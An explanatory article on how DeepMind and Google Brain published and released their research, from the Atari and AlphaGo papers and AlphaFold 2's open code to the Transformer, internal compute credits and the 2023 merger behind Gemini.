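# Research culture and publication policy at DeepMind and Google Brain

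## How AI laboratories publish, and how Google's two were set up

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a team in its research division that worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Both groups had made their names through published research, DeepMind especially with papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and Google Brain with conference papers and free software. Google began to share less in 2023, and in 2025 the press reported a six-month delay on some of the laboratory's papers. The size of that change depends on how much the two groups had disclosed before, since a laboratory can publish a long paper about a model and still withhold most of what an outsider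 would need to test it.

### Routes to publication

AI research becomes public by five main routes, and the same piece of work often takes more than one. The quickest is the preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for peer review (the process in which other specialists judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it). Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server whose stated mission is to share papers "quickly and freely" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed, *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”*, 2026). Appearing on arXiv is no evidence that a preprint's results are right, but it does date the work, which matters when two groups are after the same result.

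Conference papers carry more weight in computer science than in most other fields. The large machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR. Authors submit by a deadline, reviewers who do not know the authors' names score the papers, and more senior researchers use the scores to decide which papers to accept. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 5,290 acceptances, a little under a quarter. A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) gives the number of technical reviewers as 21,921, about one for each submission. Each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer has several papers to read. Reviewers therefore judge mainly from the text. They seldom rerun an experiment, and hardly any of them could rerun one that involved training a very large model.

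Journals are slower, and publication can take many months. An editor first decides whether to send a paper for review, and the referees may then ask for new experiments over several rounds. A journal can also make the release of data or code a condition of acceptance, which a preprint server cannot do.

A technical report is a company's own document about a model, published without peer review. It often comes with a model card, a short document stating what the model is for, how the company tested it and what its limits are. These reports and cards may describe the sources of the training data in varying detail, but according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), they typically do not include enough information for anyone to replicate the model. A blog post, the least demanding route, announces a result, usually in general terms, and may link to a more detailed document.

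Before a company's researchers can submit or post a paper through any of these routes, it must pass publication review, their employer's internal check. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict this review is, because a paper that fails it leaves no public trace unless somebody talks about it.

### What an outsider can check

A paper describes a method, and the laboratory decides separately whether to release the training data, the code that trains or runs the model, the model's weights, or access to the model through the laboratory's own servers. The weights are the numbers the model has learned in training, and nobody else can run that exact model without them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use; staged release; hosted access through a web page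 or app; access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model; downloadable weights; and a fully open system with all its components.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a laboratory trains a language model to answer medical exam questions and reports that the model got 900 out of 1,000 right.

If the laboratory publishes only a blog post, outsiders have the number but nothing to check it against. A paper lets them see which examination the team used, whether the rival models were given the same questions, and whether the method is plausible. A well-funded group could also try to build a similar model from the description. But if that model scored only 700, nobody could tell whether the original claim was wrong or the second group had missed some detail that the paper left out.

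With hosted access, a doctor can type in a few dozen questions and get a rough impression. With an API, a researcher can use a program to send all 1,000 questions, then send them again with the wording changed to check whether the score holds. Outsiders can sometimes learn more this way than the developer has disclosed. Solaiman notes that people used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API. But the laboratory still controls the server, so it may replace the model with a newer version or close the account of someone whose tests it dislikes, and the original score can then no longer be checked.

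Downloaded weights remove that dependence. Anyone with the hardware can run a fixed copy and get the same result years later, or look inside the model to study how it reaches its answers. The weights do not show how the laboratory trained the model or scored its answers. The code might reveal that the model had five attempts at each question and that the team counted the best one. Only the training data can settle whether the model was trained on the examination questions. If 400 of the questions appear in the data with their answers, and the model got all 400 right, then it answered 500 of the 600 new questions correctly, which is 83 per cent rather than the 90 per cent the laboratory reported.

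Reproducibility, meaning whether outsiders can obtain a paper's results from what its authors have released, comes in degrees. Outsiders may need only the model's weights and a list of test questions to confirm a score. To rebuild the model, they need code, data, training settings and a great deal of computing power. Most universities lack the computing power, so they cannot rebuild the model even when a company releases everything else.

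Few companies go that far. In the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) examined 95 notable models from 2025. The developers of 80 had not released the training code, while four had made it open source. In 2020 the two groups had been about equal. The most common form of release was API access, with 45 models. The research group Epoch AI hand-picked the models, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. Stanford HAI also names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models or of the data behind them. The gap in the imagined example is also common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found them most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens once people use the models. Companies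 tended to publish test results but were weak at reporting overlap between training and test material.

Google kept systems closed in this way before the change of 2023. Solaiman looked at generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and found that Google and DeepMind appeared most often at the closed end, with systems such as Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and Imagen, Google's image generator. Both companies had published papers on these systems, but outsiders could not run either one. Solaiman had some stake in openness as an employee of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models that others release, but the placement of these two systems rests on a fact about who had access. A long list of papers from these years therefore does not show that outsiders could test the models described in them.

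### Reasons to publish and reasons to refuse

Researchers ordinarily get credit for their work through papers. A paper carries the author's name, other scientists cite it, and any future employer can read it, unlike an internal memo or an improvement to a search engine. This matters most at the start of a career. In *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, Dean (2017) wrote that the team took more than 50 interns a year and aimed to publish their work at leading conferences. About a quarter of its papers that year had an intern as an author, usually a main one. The 27 people in the first year of its residency, a one-year training programme, had more than 40 papers accepted at leading conferences. A third of the team's 2017 papers also had authors from other institutions, and such academics would have had little reason to join a project whose results had to stay secret.

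Publication also exposes work to criticism. Reviewers and rival groups find errors that colleagues with the same assumptions have missed, and a result that survives their scrutiny is more valuable to its authors and to anyone who wants to build on it.

Google's managers gave their own reasons for allowing publication in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012). They wrote that spreading fundamental results brought the company feedback, collaborations and further work by others, and helped to educate its future employees. They also listed prestige as one reason technology companies pay for research. By their figures, Google published 13 papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011. They acknowledged that people sometimes criticised the company for publishing too little, and replied that its researchers could also make a difference in other ways, above all through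 products. They also described a middle course, which Google took with MapReduce, its system for spreading a computation over many machines. The company first published the high-level ideas and later released open-source versions of particular parts.

Google Brain went further in its public statements. On its mission page, Google distinguished the team from that hybrid model, said that its researchers set their own agendas, and called open dissemination "critical to a healthy exchange of ideas". Google also released its tools, including TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, which outsiders could use and improve. The page gives the team's conference record for 2017: 23 papers at NIPS, 19 at ICML and 20 at ICLR, with acceptance rates of 42, 61 and 56 per cent against averages of 20, 25 and 40. It ends with an invitation to apply for a job, which shows that the company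 also used its stated belief in openness to recruit, though that does not make the belief insincere. The acceptance rates need some care as well, because they leave out any papers the company never submitted.

Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons to withhold code and technical detail, and adds consent and privacy for training data. Publishing hurt Google competitively when OpenAI built ChatGPT with the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models, which Google's researchers had invented and published. Misuse is a particular worry with a model's weights, because a company cannot recall them once they are out. When Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with access on a server, the weights leaked within 12 days. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safety filters. Solaiman also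 gives the opposing argument, that secrecy concentrates power in the few companies able to build such systems and leaves everyone else unable to audit them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, because a company may withhold its code out of fear of competitors or of criminals and give safety as the reason in either case. Researchers and their employers also have inherently different interests in publishing. Researchers keep the credit for a paper when they change jobs, while the employer bears the loss if a competitor makes better use of the idea.

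### The two laboratories from 2010 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, meaning systems that could handle many kinds of task rather than just one, as earlier programs did. Google Brain began a year later at X, Google's division for speculative projects. Google DeepMind says Brain's original purpose was to explore how AI could transform Google's products and services. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 (Semafor, *Google DeepMind boss steps down*, 2026) but kept the two labs separate for nine years.

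Google Brain belonged to Google Research, the wider research division, and most of its staff worked at headquarters in Mountain View, California. DeepMind stayed in London. Until early 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind's finances under "Other Bets", the heading for ventures with less immediate effect on the business. Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. Both laboratories had some distance from the product teams, Google Brain because it was free to choose its projects and DeepMind because of its separate standing in the company.

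OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and DeepMind, announced in *Google DeepMind* that the Brain team would leave Google Research and join DeepMind to form a single unit. Hassabis became its chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams. Google Research continued under James Manyika, working on fields such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health, so a Google paper from after the merger does not necessarily come from Google DeepMind. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, also told staff that a new scientific board would oversee the progress and direction of research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep-learning team.

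Three years later, on 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would take over the whole laboratory as senior vice-president, in charge of both frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Hassabis would give up daily operations to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Dean left Google the same day after 27 years. His new company is Discovery Loop. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Google would invest in it and that Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, were going with him.

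Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai, and the laboratory he heads no longer has its own chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as a result. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Kavukcuoglu was still in charge at the end of November, when the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (*谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在*, 2026) reported an interview in which he called being at the frontier of the technology the top priority.

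## DeepMind's papers in Nature and Science, from Atari to AlphaFold 2

Between 2015 and 2021 DeepMind published its best-known results in *Nature* or *Science*, although most machine-learning research appears at conferences. Journal publication gave each result a fixed date, so the paper, the company's announcement and the newspaper stories could come out together. With the papers, DeepMind released source code for its Atari-playing program in 2015 and both code and weights for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It released neither for the board-game programs AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

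### Atari and AlphaGo

In February 2015 *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play Atari 2600 games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the game score. The program received only the screen pixels, the score and a list of possible actions, and it used the same network design and settings for every game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, it scored above 75 in more than half of the games. They posted this account on Google's research blog on 25 February, a day before the date on the journal issue.

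DeepMind released the source code with the paper. The licence in the code package, *DQN 3.0*, forbids commercial use and permits academic use only for evaluating and reviewing the paper's claims. The package has no trained weights, so users have to train the program on each game, but they don't need to supply training data because the program produces its own by playing. *Google DeepMind Publishes Atari Q Learner Source Code* describes running the code successfully, though a reader who tried to follow the same instructions got stuck installing two of the components. The main program file has a 2014 copyright notice, so DeepMind had written at least part of the code by the year before publication.

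The dates are much clearer for AlphaGo, because outsiders saw it play months before the paper came out. Go is a board game with about 10^170 legal positions and about 250 possible moves in a typical turn, too many to search exhaustively. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games between human experts, then had it play against itself, and used the resulting networks to guide its search for a move.

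DeepMind tested AlphaGo against Fan Hui, the European champion, in London on 5–9 October 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match and described the week in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. A colleague had phoned to ask whether he was free that week but could not tell him why, and DeepMind explained the event only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Fan played five games in the mornings, with an hour on the clock, and five faster ones in the afternoons. The 5–0 score that DeepMind announced refers to the morning games. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, also saw AlphaGo beat Fan and later reported from its next match, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*.

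The result stayed secret for almost sixteen weeks. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, came out the same day as the paper and reported that the program had also won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui* lists stories in six national newspapers on 28 January 2016 alone. The wait was partly due to peer review and partly DeepMind's choice, since it could have posted a preprint in the autumn, as it did with AlphaZero two years later.

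DeepMind released no code or weights with the paper, so outsiders had to rely on the description and the records of the games. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on four of the games for Manning's article, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it was ready for the world's best players. In March 2016 it beat one of them, Lee Sedol, by four games to one in Seoul. Google DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched. The match was better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than anything a peer reviewer could have checked from a manuscript, but it did not help other researchers build such a program.

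### Hiring, author credit and small teams

Publishing in leading journals suited the people DeepMind hired. One former employee told Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that the company had "bought academia" by recruiting so many of the best professors and graduates. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, said DeepMind had asked its senior recruits to replicate an academic setting inside a company, which he thought AlphaGo and AlphaFold had needed.

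Another former researcher described the incentives in an early 2023 interview, quoted in the newsletter essay *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*. Recruits were building an academic CV, which meant being the first author of a paper (usually the person who did most of the work) or the last (usually the senior researcher in charge). Only two people could get credit this way, so staff preferred speculative projects with two or three members, argued over the order of names, and turned down work that would not make them first or last author. Managers reinforced this by promoting people for first authorship. A project with 50 people was unheard of until large language models arrived.

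This is one person's account, and the researcher was drawing a contrast with OpenAI, but it fits the author lists of the board-game papers in one respect. David Silver comes first and Demis Hassabis last on all three. The teams, however, were much larger than two or three. AlphaGo had 20 developers, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, and the paper has 20 authors. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17, including Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten. A note in the AlphaZero preprint credits two others with contributing as much as Silver, which is a common way to share first authorship. So the laboratory could assemble a large group when it wanted a major result, and most of the group accepted a place in the middle of the list, probably because a paper in *Nature* was worth more to them than a lesser paper with their own name first.

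### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, learned Go without using human games. Its single network took a board position and output a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure used these numbers to look ahead along promising lines and choose a move. After many games against itself, the program adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its estimate came closer to the actual result. The improved network then played the next games. A smaller version became stronger than any human in three days, and a larger one trained for 40 days.

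DeepMind departed from its usual order with AlphaZero by posting a preprint in December 2017, before the *Science* version appeared in 2018. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) claimed that one method could master chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. They reported using 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the networks. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo, though it lost eight games, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

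The conditions of the chess match matter because the two programs worked so differently. AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs and examined 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish examined 70 million, using 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing earlier analysis. Each side had one minute a move. Stockfish is open source, so anyone who thought it needed more memory or a more flexible clock could change those settings, but nobody outside the company could run AlphaZero against it. The preprint included several example games.

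### Rebuilding AlphaZero

A group at Facebook set out to build a public version of AlphaZero for Go. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, wrote that the missing code and models, combined with the computing power required, made DeepMind's approach very hard to reproduce, study or improve. They had to work from DeepMind's papers, which left out some details. The AlphaZero paper did not specify how many past games the program kept for training, so they used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000. Neither paper gave the constant that balances trying unfamiliar moves against pursuing those that already look good, so they settled on 1.5. They also could not work out how much computing power AlphaGo Zero had used in total, because DeepMind had not disclosed how many machines played the training games, which was probably the most computationally demanding part.

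The Facebook team used 2,000 GPUs, the graphics processors on which most laboratories train neural networks, to play games and another eight to train the network. The main run lasted about 16 days and produced about 20 million games. The program reached superhuman strength after nine days. One GPU would have taken about 49 years to play the games from those nine days, so a university group could not do the same.

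To measure playing strength, the team had already matched a prototype from April 2018 against four professionals from the world's top 30, including the players ranked third and fifth. The prototype won all 20 games, taking up to 50 seconds a move while the humans had no time limit. The team could not have reproduced this model because it had changed the code during training. The main run started from scratch and produced a model about 150 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 70 per cent of games against the prototype.

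Facebook released the code, both models and the self-play games, so outsiders could now examine a program of this type for faults. Tian and colleagues found that the program's strength rose and fell during training, and that it never fully mastered "ladders", long forced sequences in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Facebook AI (2019) later added a Windows version and an analysis of 87,000 professional games. Cai (2019) quoted a claim that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using the program to study.

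Volunteers took a cheaper approach with Leela Zero, for Go, and its sister project Leela Chess Zero. Both follow DeepMind's published method, but their programmers had no weights to start from and no data centre in which to compute them. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the calculation of those weights as a community effort, and according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), the contributors donate time on their own GPUs. Self-play is easy to divide up this way because each game is independent, so a home computer can play a few and send in the results. The approach worked in both games, though more slowly than Facebook's. In a test against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo prototype won 980 games and lost 18.

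The open projects then drew on one another. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) notes that Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's networks. The paper also introduced another open program, KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, based on an estimate of ELF's computing use. This comparison was possible only because Facebook had released ELF OpenGo's model and training games. Researchers could compare a new program with AlphaZero only through the figures DeepMind chose to publish.

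### AlphaFold 2: from the contest to the code

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what a protein does. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests programs that predict it. The organisers hand out amino-acid sequences for proteins whose structures are not yet public, and later compare the predictions with the structures found by experiment. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin in late 2020, so the contest had independently confirmed its accuracy before any paper on it existed.

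DeepMind presented an outline at the contest's conference and promised the details in a peer-reviewed paper. The outline had five main points, according to *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021). AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, rather than from statistics about them as earlier programs had. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. Information passed back and forth between one track for the sequence and another for the distances between its parts. A further component refined the positions of the atoms directly, and DeepMind had trained the whole system together, from sequence to finished structure. A specialist could learn from the outline what kind of network to try, but it left out how to connect the parts.

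Baek and colleagues belonged to David Baker's group at the University of Washington, whose entry at CASP14 was second to AlphaFold 2. They tried many ways of connecting the parts of their network and got a clear improvement from a two-track design. They then added a third track, for positions in three dimensions, and let information pass between all three throughout the network. The result, RoseTTAFold, did better on the CASP14 proteins than every entry except AlphaFold 2. They suggested that limited hardware might account for part of the remaining gap. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on individual predictions, while one version of RoseTTAFold needed roughly ten minutes on a single consumer GPU for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, after a search for related sequences that took about an hour and a half.

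CAMEO, a continuous blind test, compared RoseTTAFold with other public servers from 15 May 2021. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold outperformed them all on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group released it in June, and for about a month it was the best such program available to other scientists. They submitted more than 4,500 proteins to its server in that month, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold accurate protein structure prediction accessible to all* (2021).

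Both papers came out on 15 July 2021, Baker's in *Science* and DeepMind's in *Nature*. DeepMind released an open-source version of AlphaFold 2 the same day, according to Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. In the blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a scientist complained of "eight long months of waiting" and found little new in the main text, but praised the supplement's painstaking description of the network. The code covered the whole prediction pipeline, and the scientist checked that it ran on any protein.

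DeepMind also made the weights available for download, so a laboratory could use the program without training it. The main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, an already public archive of structures found by experiment. The team also built and released one of the sequence databases, which contained 2.2 billion protein sequences. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the main stages of training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. That was a large job for a university, but much smaller than generating AlphaZero's games on 5,000 TPUs.

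A week later DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory released 350,000 predicted structures, including those of all 20,000 or so human proteins, as Chemistry World reported in *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* lists the licence for the human structures as CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source. The collection has since grown to more than 200 million predictions, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*.

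### Did a rival hasten the release?

RoseTTAFold was available a month before AlphaFold 2, and pressure from the academics may have led DeepMind to publish when it did. The shared publication date is some support for this. *Nature* also published the AlphaFold 2 paper as an unedited manuscript, which suggests a rush at the end. But *Nature* could have had its own reasons for speed, as biologists had been waiting for the result since the contest.

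Other dates suggest that competition did not cause the publication itself. DeepMind had promised a paper in 2020. For one test in the paper, the team used a copy of the Protein Data Bank downloaded on 15 February 2021, three months before RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO. The paper also gives running times for the open-source code, which was notably faster than the contest version. The predictions for the human proteins and a second paper about them were ready a week later. DeepMind could hardly have done all this in the month after RoseTTAFold came out.

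DeepMind could have published the AlphaFold 2 paper without releasing the code, as it did with AlphaZero. Facebook released ELF OpenGo's code in May 2018, but DeepMind still withheld AlphaZero's when the *Science* paper appeared later that year. An open rival was evidently not enough to make DeepMind release a program. With AlphaFold 2, a large group of biologists also wanted to use the program every day, and had wanted to since the contest, well before RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold may have brought the release forward by some weeks, but the evidence does not support a larger effect.

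### Scrutiny or publicity

Journal review did little to establish the claims that made headlines. Lee Sedol tested AlphaGo in public, and the CASP organisers tested AlphaFold 2 before its paper came out. The journal papers mainly added descriptions of the methods, which varied in quality. The AlphaFold 2 supplement included pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the program), and the paper reported experiments that removed one component at a time to measure its contribution. But *Science* accepted the AlphaZero paper even though it left out details that the Facebook team had to guess.

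DeepMind's publicity is easy to document, especially for AlphaGo, whose secret match was announced the day the paper came out. But universities also time their announcements to journal publication. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the press release for RoseTTAFold, came out on the day of the *Science* paper and pointed out that DeepMind, unlike Baker's group, had not already made its method freely available. A press campaign is therefore a poor guide to a paper's scientific value.

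A more serious criticism is that a company can use a journal's authority to support a result that nobody else can check. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues made this criticism in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a 2024 letter to *Nature* about AlphaFold 2's successor, which had been published without code. They argued that such limited disclosure was suitable for an announcement on a company website, but that using a scientific journal for it subverts scientific publishing. They also praised AlphaFold 2, because other scientists had extended its open code to new problems such as protein design.

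By that standard the AlphaZero paper also falls short, but it was considerably more useful than a website announcement. Facebook, the Leela volunteers and the Chinese company Tencent, which built a Go program called PhoenixGo, all produced strong programs from DeepMind's published descriptions. They had to supply the computing power themselves, and Facebook used 2,000 GPUs for more than two weeks. A biologist could download AlphaFold 2 and predict the structure of a typical protein on a single GPU.

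## Who chose the research, from the Transformer to Gemini

DeepMind chose protein structure as a research goal and assembled a team to work on it. Google Brain's most influential paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), introduced the transformer and started with colleagues talking over lunch. Most of its eight authors worked at Google Brain or elsewhere in Google Research. In 2023, Google assigned both laboratories to one programme, Gemini, and senior managers set its priorities. Former staff have said that the earlier freedom led to Google's discoveries but also let OpenAI exploit them first.

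### The Transformer paper

Before 2017 most language programs used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. A transformer processes the whole passage at once. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give every other word, using attention, a technique that AlphaFold 2 later applied to proteins. In "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", for example, attention can link "she" to "Maria". Noam Shazeer, one of the authors, developed the mechanism for making several such comparisons in parallel, according to *AI Transformed*, an interview with him. The comparisons do not depend on one another, so many chips can work on them at once, which made much larger language models practical.

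Llion Jones, another co-author, later described the project as "very organic, bottom up". In VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he recalls that it grew out of lunchtime conversations and scribbles on an office whiteboard, and that the group was free to spend time on it. The article quotes him as saying they "didn't actually have a good idea", but the TED Talks Daily transcript has "did", which makes better sense because it means the group was free to pursue an idea once it thought it had a good one. Jones, now chief technology officer of the start-up Sakana AI, told the story to argue that researchers have become too fixed on transformers, which gave him a reason to stress how loose the arrangements were.

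OpenAI quickly adopted the design. David Luan, who led engineering there, helped finish the paper on GPT-2, one of its early language models. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 interview, he recalls that the section describing the model was about a paragraph long because the model was a standard transformer with a few changes. He and his colleague Alec Radford expected established researchers to hate it for its lack of novelty. Google had published the design in enough detail for a competitor to use it with few changes, and OpenAI could concentrate on making the model bigger.

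### Free projects and free papers

Brian Lee worked on a Google Brain team that applied machine learning to smell, until Google laid him off in January 2023. He had drafted an essay about the laboratory a month earlier, and he published it on his blog, Modern Descartes, six days after the merger as *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023). He wanted to explain why a company would employ hundreds of people on research with no evident product, at about ten times what a university would pay.

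Google Brain let researchers choose their own projects, and his team was an extreme case. Google Research's *Google Brain Team* page describes the projects as a portfolio with different time horizons and levels of risk. Even interns and residents often left with conference papers. Lee adds that for some time Google tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company. This in effect rewarded publishing, since a researcher who kept a good result secret would have had less to show a promotion committee.

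Lee gives three reasons why Google allowed this. Papers brought prestige, which helped Google hire engineers as well as researchers. Employees could also resign and take their knowledge with them, so secrecy would not have protected it for long. The third reason, which he calls the catalyst theory, is more specific to Google. The company had a billion users and the computers to serve them, so it could expect to profit from progress in language technology no matter who made it. Publishing the transformer encouraged others to work on a problem that Google wanted solved. This made sense as long as few others could use the results on the same scale, and Lee thought OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft had changed that. He reached this view before Google began to share less in 2023.

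Google hoped for a similar benefit from its free software. Lee points out that competitors had needed five to ten years to build workable alternatives to earlier Google systems such as MapReduce, even though they could copy from Google's papers. When Google released TensorFlow, he thought it had established another such lead. TensorFlow was useful to outsiders and won Google a large audience, but within a few years the rival library PyTorch, running on Nvidia's chips, had overtaken TensorFlow and Google's TPUs. Lee thinks this happened because machine learning was too new to have high barriers to entry. He had taught himself enough in about two years to work alongside the researchers at Brain, and the number of people in the field was growing by about 25 per cent a year.

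### Buying chips with credits

Researchers needed computing power to pursue the projects they chose, and Google Brain allocated it through an internal market. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, told Bloomberg that each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand (*Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, The Star, 2026). Nobody had to persuade a manager that an idea was worth a few chips. Former employees also said that until fairly recently, models were small enough that a meaningful project needed little computing power.

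After OpenAI, Luan spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to run Google Brain. He says that in this market, anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working.

Suppose 20 researchers each have credits for 50 chips, and one of them wants to train a model on all 1,000 for two months. The other 19 would have to give up their own experiments, and the papers they hoped to write, for a share in a project that may fail. If some of them refuse, the model must be smaller or train for longer. Refusing is reasonable from each researcher's point of view, especially if promotion depends on recognition for their own work.

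Luan thinks this is why OpenAI rather than Google built GPT-3, the 2020 language model that came before ChatGPT. Shazeer was already talking about a model with a trillion parameters (weights), and Google had the chips and many of the inventors. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Google would get there first. He thinks Google should have given Shazeer half its TPUs. He says a research leader's job is to move people and resources towards the few ideas that are working and close down some of the others, and that Google had no practice at this.

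Goldie remembers the market more kindly. Researchers pooled their credits, and one could use a colleague's share while the colleague slept or was on holiday. She called this a powerful way to "bond together and make something happen". Cooperation was therefore possible, but borrowing chips overnight suits a short experiment better than a training run that needs them day and night for weeks. Luan worked on both sides, but he also led the team that won and would naturally credit OpenAI's focus for the result. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because the market could help a few friends work together and also obstruct a project the size of GPT-3.

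### One model, chosen from above

Google justified merging the laboratories largely by the need to change this way of working. Hassabis told staff in April 2023 that building more capable AI required greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. The new unit was to combine the researchers of both laboratories with Google's computing power. The two had different habits, since DeepMind had been run more from the top than Google Brain. Together they built Gemini, a single model intended for text, images and other kinds of data. Jeff Dean explains that the name refers to twins in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

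A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. He wanted the work that used the most computing power in one place, and a single point of contact for product teams building on the models. He credited the earlier merger with speeding up Gemini, and said that combining the infrastructure teams had allowed "smarter compute allocation". He then moved the people behind the Gemini chatbot from the search and advertising division to Google DeepMind, which Peers, in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, considered a belated repair. In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu became Google's chief AI architect, to bring models into products faster. According to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, he was already briefing other parts of the company on what future models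 would probably be able to do, so that product developers could plan for it.

Some researchers disliked the change. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees for a 17 June 2024 article, which PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* summarises. Some said researchers were frustrated at having to follow guidelines they felt were imposed from above. Two described growing fatigue, which Gemini's early mishaps had made worse. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he was learning more about launching products, while the product teams were learning to handle a technology that can behave unpredictably in public. A former engineer quoted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) complains more strongly that people who joined before 2023 thought they were entering a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to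 build products for Google".

Hassabis may have shared some of these doubts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly deeply frustrated by Google AI Deepmind merger* relays claims that anonymous insiders made to The Information. They said he had considered leaving Google before the merger and later reorganised parts of the laboratory to restore the importance of pure research. If these second-hand claims are right, even the head of the laboratory had to work to protect research that did not serve a product.

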